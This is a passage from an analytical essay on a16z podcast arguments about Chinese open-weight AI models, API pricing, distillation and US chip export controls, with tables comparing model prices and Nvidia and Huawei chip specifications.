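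Open weights also provide a partial remedy. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. If R1 had been closed, only DeepSeek could have done this. Most users, however, will not retrain the model and will get its default answers.

How much this matters depends on how many people use Chinese models, and a16z's figures on that should be treated with caution. Ramaswamy and Perault write that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The number appears to come from Casado, who told The Economist in August 2025 that a startup pitching to a16z with an open model had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. His estimate is one investor's impression of the companies he meets, and it leaves out startups that use closed models.

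Their other figure is that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. It comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. a16z is an investor in OpenRouter. Over the year the study covered, Chinese open models averaged about 13% of the weekly text that OpenRouter handled, starting near 1% and coming close to 30% only in their best weeks. Open models from the rest of the world averaged slightly more, at 13.7%. Usage of the Chinese models grew mostly in the second half of 2025, so the average understates their share by the end. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare and switch between models, and the study did not count people using ChatGPT's app, companies buying directly from an AI lab or anyone running a model on their own machines.

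### What open releases do to prices

Andreessen's economic argument applies even if open models win few customers. When an open model appears, he said, the price of a closed model of the same quality drops to the cost of running the open one. If the price stayed higher, customers could rent computers and run the free weights themselves.

R1 and o1 make a good price comparison because they scored about equally well on standard benchmarks. The table gives their prices per million tokens and the cost of a job with 2,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, a plausible load for a reasoning model.

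| Model | Launch | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | late 2024 | $15.00 | $60.00 | $0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $0.023 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | $1.10 | $4.40 | $0.046 |

R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1. OpenAI did not cut o1's price to match, but eleven days after R1's release it launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that cost about 93% less than o1 and twice as much as R1. This broadly fits Andreessen's account, but OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, so competition from DeepSeek can't explain the whole drop.

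Prices did not fall all the way to the cost of inference either. In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of running V3 and R1. Renting the chips would have cost $87,072, and the day's traffic would have brought in $562,027 if every user had paid R1's list price. On those figures, inference cost about 15% of the list price. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower, because it offered discounts and a free app.

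Ramaswamy and Perault cite research finding that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. Some customers may not have looked for cheaper models, but others presumably found the closed models better or easier to use, in which case the $25 billion overstates the benefit of switching.

If prices ever fell to the cost of inference, no revenue would be left to pay for training the next model. Andreessen said prices that low would be bad for the closed laboratories and good for everybody else, but everybody else would benefit only as long as someone kept paying for training. Companies that earn their money elsewhere might do that. Nvidia has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October 2026, and Zhou points out that more people running open models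 means more demand for Nvidia's chips.

### Distillation

Patel suggested to Andreessen that Chinese laboratories let Americans invest in building models and then distil the results. Andreessen agreed that China was "for sure" doing some of this and that some people would call it unfair. But he said a fair amount of distillation happens in the United States too, since anyone who can question a model can train on its answers. He added that the American models are distillations of other people's work, much of it published.

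His last point is a fair reply to a laboratory that trained on books and websites without asking and now objects when someone trains on its answers. But the two cases differ because a distilled model competes directly with the one it learned from, and its maker has avoided part of the cost, while a book doesn't usually compete with a chatbot. The American complaints of 2026 were also about scale. Zhou wrote that in October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic said its new defences had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%.

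The government has trouble doing this for them. PBS quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". American companies also benefit from the resulting models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on one of Moonshot's open models.

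Anthropic's defences against distillation may settle part of the argument. If Chinese laboratories keep up as American companies block distillation, Andreessen was right to credit their engineering. If they fall further behind, their low prices depended on American companies' spending, and his argument about price is somewhat weaker.

### Wanting America to win

"I definitely want America to win," Andreessen told Patel, and then said with approval that open source was working. He also said that open source might displace both American and Chinese platforms, as Linux displaced the proprietary versions of Unix, leaving neither country in control of the dominant one. That is hard to reconcile with his warning about values, because who trained the weights matters little if they become common property like Linux, but a great deal if Chinese weights carry Chinese values to whoever uses them.

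Horowitz says America competes through openness, because it lets everybody contribute. Midha was less comfortable with the results. Fortune (2025) reported that he told an audience in Riyadh in October 2025 that the speed at which open source had accelerated the geopolitical race "has not been great".

The loss to America from releasing a model depends on how capable the model is. Chinese laboratories gain little from American weights that are weaker than their own, but weights several months ahead of theirs would give them the lead, and no later rule on chips or exports could reverse that. The January 2025 rule used a similar comparison to exempt closed models weaker than the best open ones. Ramaswamy and Perault ask for export rules to keep exempting open source and propose no limit based on capability.

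American companies mostly choose to keep their strongest models closed. That protects the American lead but does little for a16z's other aim of getting the world's developers to build on American models. Developers have little reason to leave Kimi K3 for an American open model that is worse and no cheaper, and if an American company releases a better one, Moonshot can download it too.

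## The episodes on chip export controls

A government has a better chance of controlling who gets advanced AI chips than who gets published weights, because few companies can make the chips and anyone can copy the weights. The a16z shows argued consistently for open models but took no common position on chips. Andreessen presented both sides without choosing one, and the other detailed discussions came from guests who disagreed with one another.

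### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its restricted H100 but had slower links to other chips. A year later the administration stopped using link speed as a criterion, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed far more slowly but had excellent memory, which the rules did not limit. In December 2024 the administration also cut off China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

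The diffusion rule followed on 13 January 2025. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Gregory Allen called it the Biden administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since October 2022. As well as controlling closed models' weights, the rule required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

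By then the new administration had also stopped sales of the H20 by sending letters to the companies concerned in April. It reversed the ban in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. CNAS's *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025) questioned whether this arrangement was legal. Later that month Nvidia halted H20 production for China, according to CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production*.

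In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD: Trump to Sell H200s to China* pointed out that earlier the same day, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced an operation against the smuggling of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In January 2026 the Commerce Department added the change to its rules and began judging H200 applications case by case.

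Computing speed matters most for training, but inference depends most on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads stored data, because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights as it generates an answer.

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | restricted since October 2022 |
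| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 3.35 | legal to sell to China until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 | open to approved buyers since December 2025 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 8.0 | outside the H200 decision |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 3.2 | China's own chip |

### Andreessen's two sides

Andreessen discussed chip export controls near the end of his February 2026 conversation with Cisco's Jeetu Patel on The a16z Show. He said the argument for them is that withholding America's best chips denies China what it could do with them. The argument against them is that this gives China more reason to build its own chip industry and "ultimately leapfrog us". He called that a very big deal but did not say which argument was stronger. He also said that a16z was "not really active in chips that much".

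He had made a similar remark a month earlier in a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), where he said that chips were mostly for big companies. But there he treated Chinese chips partly as welcome competition, while in February he treated the Chinese chip industry only as a danger to the United States. In the earlier episode, he said that Nvidia's profits would draw in AMD, the cloud companies, startups and the Chinese, and that within five years AI chips would probably be cheap and plentiful, which would help the companies a16z invests in.

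In December 2025, a16z co-led a $475 million investment in Unconventional AI, a startup designing new computing hardware for AI. But its larger interests are in companies that use chips, and those interests conflict. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD: H20 Drama* that selling AI chips to China helps Nvidia and hurts American AI companies, which then face stronger competitors. a16z owns shares in several of those American companies. It also backs startups that build on Chinese open models, which would presumably improve if their makers had better chips. These conflicting interests may explain why the partners have not argued about chips as they have about open models.

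Other investors and companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND who appeared with Miller, said most American AI companies avoided criticising chip sales because they depended on Nvidia. He noted that Anthropic, which did criticise the sales, was moving towards chips from Google and Amazon.

### Selling to allies and selling to China

David Sacks, then the White House "AI and crypto czar", made the most forceful case against controls on the a16z Show. He spoke with Andreessen, Horowitz and Torenberg in *David Sacks* (2025), which the show ran again the next summer as *Replay 2025* (2026). He mainly criticized the diffusion rule. He argued that in Silicon Valley the winner is whoever has the most users and developers, whereas Washington wanted to hoard the technology. He said countries that could not buy American chips would buy Chinese ones,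 creating what he called "a Huawei Belt and Road".

Sacks was much less definite about China. He said that deciding what to sell there would always be complicated, because China was an adversary and could use chips for military purposes. He did not say which sales he would allow, and the next question was about energy. Although a16z advertises the episode as covering export controls, it includes a strong argument for selling to Saudi Arabia but very little about selling to China.

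He overstated the earlier policy when he said that the Gulf states "weren't allowed to buy chips". From October 2023 their purchases needed licences, and Microsoft obtained some for the United Arab Emirates. His warning about Huawei depends on how many chips the company can export. Trump administration officials put its 2025 output of AI chips at about 200,000, too few even for Chinese customers.

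Sales to other countries are also harder to separate from sales to China than Sacks suggested. Heim said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was building large clusters in Malaysia, where it could use chips it could not import into China. Smugglers can also buy chips in one country and ship them to another. One purpose of the diffusion rule was to close such routes, and Sacks's argument about winning users includes no other way to close them.

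Heim preferred to rent out computing power. Chinese companies could legally use American cloud services, and the owner of the chips could cut off a customer with military links. He praised the arrangement in the Emirates, where Microsoft would run the data centre, so he and Sacks were fairly close on that point.

### What the H20 was worth

a16z republished the ChinaTalk conversation on its own feed on 14 August 2025, days after the 15% deal. Miller thought that both camps wanted America to lead in AI. One wanted to hold back Chinese companies by limiting their computing power. The other, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, wanted to get China "addicted" to American technology. Miller said the open questions were how dependent China would let itself become and whether Washington could ever use that dependence.

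Trump had called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei already made an equivalent. Heim disagreed. The H20 is about seven times slower than the H100 at computing, but its memory is faster, and he said no Chinese chip matched it. Reasoning models had made that memory more valuable because they produce long answers. Developers also use such answers to train their next models, so a good inference chip helps with training too.

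He considered quantity even more important than quality. Nvidia might sell China a million H20s, five times Huawei's estimated output for the year. By the table's figures, a million H20s have slightly less total computing speed than 200,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, so the sale would roughly double China's new supply for training. But it would add more than six times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's chips provided. Someone worried about inference therefore had good reason to oppose the sale, even if someone worried about training could accept it.

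The H200 decision four months later removed most of that distinction. A million H200s would have about six times the computing speed and more than seven times the bandwidth of Huawei's 2025 output.

Heim said he would gladly trade H20s for a concession on national security, but 15% of the revenue was "just money". The host, Jordan Schneider, raised another argument for selling, which he associated with the analyst Ben Thompson. The argument is that China has less reason to attack Taiwan if it relies on chips made there. Schneider thought chips would be about the twelfth thing on a Chinese leader's mind. Miller added that most of the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan are for phones and PCs, and those sales had continued.

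### Whether DeepSeek shows that the controls failed

Sacks said DeepSeek had discredited the Biden officials' belief that China was too far behind to matter. He was probably right that they had underestimated Chinese labs. After R1 appeared, many people made the stronger claim that DeepSeek's success proved the chip controls useless.

The chips DeepSeek used are poor evidence for that. It trained V3 on H800s, which shows that the first version of the controls had a large gap, but the government had closed that gap more than a year before V3 came out. In September 2023, a month before the government closed it, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote that the controls were clearly failing. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, later found that the rules had slowed China's progress, although Chinese companies routinely exploited loopholes and could still get H100s through resellers.

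The later rule could slow training considerably. V3's training took about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. On the same number of H20s, at a seventh of the speed, it would have taken more than a year. DeepSeek could have bought more H20s to make up the difference, but the same run would have cost much more.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also saw the controls as a serious obstacle. He said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money, but the embargo on advanced chips. Tim Fist, who studies AI chip policy, quoted him in 2025 testimony to the House Science Committee. Liang had a reason to blame the embargo, because doing so made his engineers' work look more impressive. But he said this before V3 and R1 made DeepSeek famous, and his claim is consistent with the effort his engineers put into saving computing power.

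None of this proves that the controls achieved their purpose, since DeepSeek still produced a model close to the American ones. But a policy can make a rival slower and poorer without stopping it, and we can't tell from DeepSeek's success alone how much further it would have got with unlimited chips.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

There is a plausible way for export controls to help Chinese chipmakers. Miller said that Alibaba and Tencent would rather build on Nvidia's chips, which are better and come with CUDA, the software that most AI developers already use. But if Washington may cut them off at any time, they have a reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. Heim agreed that the two companies were hedging this way and that Huawei's software would improve with more users.

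But he doubted that selling them chips would prevent it. Beijing regarded its own chip industry as an existential priority, and demand for better phone chips would improve Chinese factories whatever happened in AI. He said Volkswagen had sold cars in China for years without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

What happened after the H20 ban was lifted supports Heim's argument. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "kill switches", and state television warned of hidden access to the chips. Schneider suspected that this was a bargaining tactic to make sales look harmless in Washington, but Nvidia's halt in production suggests that the pressure affected orders. Andreessen himself said in January that Americans generally understood Beijing to have told DeepSeek to build its next model only on Chinese chips. Such an order would create customers for Huawei even when American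 chips are available.

Dylan Patel, the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, discussed Huawei's prospects on a16z's *Dylan Patel on the AI Chip Race* (2025). The episode was mainly about Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel, but by a16z's timecodes about 17 minutes were about Huawei and Chinese manufacturing. One speaker summarised Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang as warning that supporters of controls were betting that China would not be able to manufacture, when its ability to do so was "a matter of when not if". The speakers also discussed the obstacles, above all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which requires some imported equipment to make. Two weeks earlier, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had also named HBM as the bottleneck.

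Patel's figures suggest that this bottleneck limits growth more than it limited output in 2025. In a talk that year, summarised by AI Engineer, he estimated that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, partly by buying packages abroad and removing the memory. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would supply about 1.6 million chips, or eight years of production at 200,000 a year. He also thought that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had tools for 50,000 wafers a month but was using its most advanced production for phone chips. Miller took this as a sign that China's leaders did not see themselves in an urgent race for powerful AI.

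Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Sacks cited its CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend chips, as proof that America was "not the only game in town". The system works and has the raw computing speed of about 130 B200s, but it needs so many chips that Huawei's estimated output for 2025 would fill only about 520 such systems. Heim put American production that year at around 10 million chips. If those were on average as fast as an H100, the total computing speed of Huawei's output was less than 2% of America's.

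The gap may have narrowed since. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, which implies that the official estimate of 200,000 was low. Huawei's flagship for 2026 is the Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI. By Huawei's rating, it is about half as fast as an H200 at 8-bit calculations and less than a quarter as fast as a B200.

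The 950 is also some of the best evidence that controls can speed up Chinese work. Less than a year after the ban on HBM sales, Huawei announced that the chip would use memory Huawei had designed itself, and promised a version with four terabytes a second of bandwidth, as much as the H20. A month earlier, Heim had said that China could not yet mass-produce HBM3, the type of memory in the H20. But designing such memory is easier than making millions of working stacks, and to make them China still needs equipment that the controls cover.

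The effect therefore depends on what Washington restricts. A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on memory and chipmaking machines limits how many Huawei can serve. Selling H200s while keeping the limits on equipment, as Washington has done since December 2025, takes some customers from Huawei but immediately gives Chinese AI companies much more computing power. Heim said he would object far more strongly to selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines than to selling it AI chips.

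### Whether efficiency makes up for scarcity

Jeetu Patel suggested to Andreessen that Chinese laboratories optimise so well because they lack the fastest chips. Andreessen agreed and quoted the investor Don Valentine's rule that more startups die of indigestion than of starvation. He said people who can't get the best chips learn to "hyper optimize the older ones".

That explains why DeepSeek worked so hard on efficiency, but it doesn't explain why the advantage should last, since American laboratories can use its published methods too. If one company has 50 times the computing power of another and both become ten times more efficient, the first is still 50 times ahead. American laboratories also keep many of their own methods secret, so they may learn more from DeepSeek than it learns from them.

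Efficiency helps more when the aim is to reach a fixed level of ability. If a Chinese model is good enough for a company's customer service, the company may not care that an American one is better. Andreessen made this point in January, when he said that many jobs don't need Einstein. But he overstated his example, a Kimi model that he said matched GPT-5's reasoning and could run on one or two MacBooks. The model's trillion or so weights take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and no MacBook then on sale had more than 128 gigabytes of memory.

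The Chinese laboratories' small lag in 2026 suggests that the shortage of chips has delayed them by months rather than years. They have kept up partly through efficient engineering, but also by distilling American models, renting computing power abroad and buying smuggled chips.

The shortage matters more once a model has millions of users, since every answer takes computing power. Open weights offer a way around this, because customers in America and Europe can run a model published by Moonshot or DeepSeek on Nvidia chips that their own cloud companies bought legally. Chip controls can limit the computing power a Chinese laboratory has for training and for its own service, but they do little to limit the use of its open models abroad.
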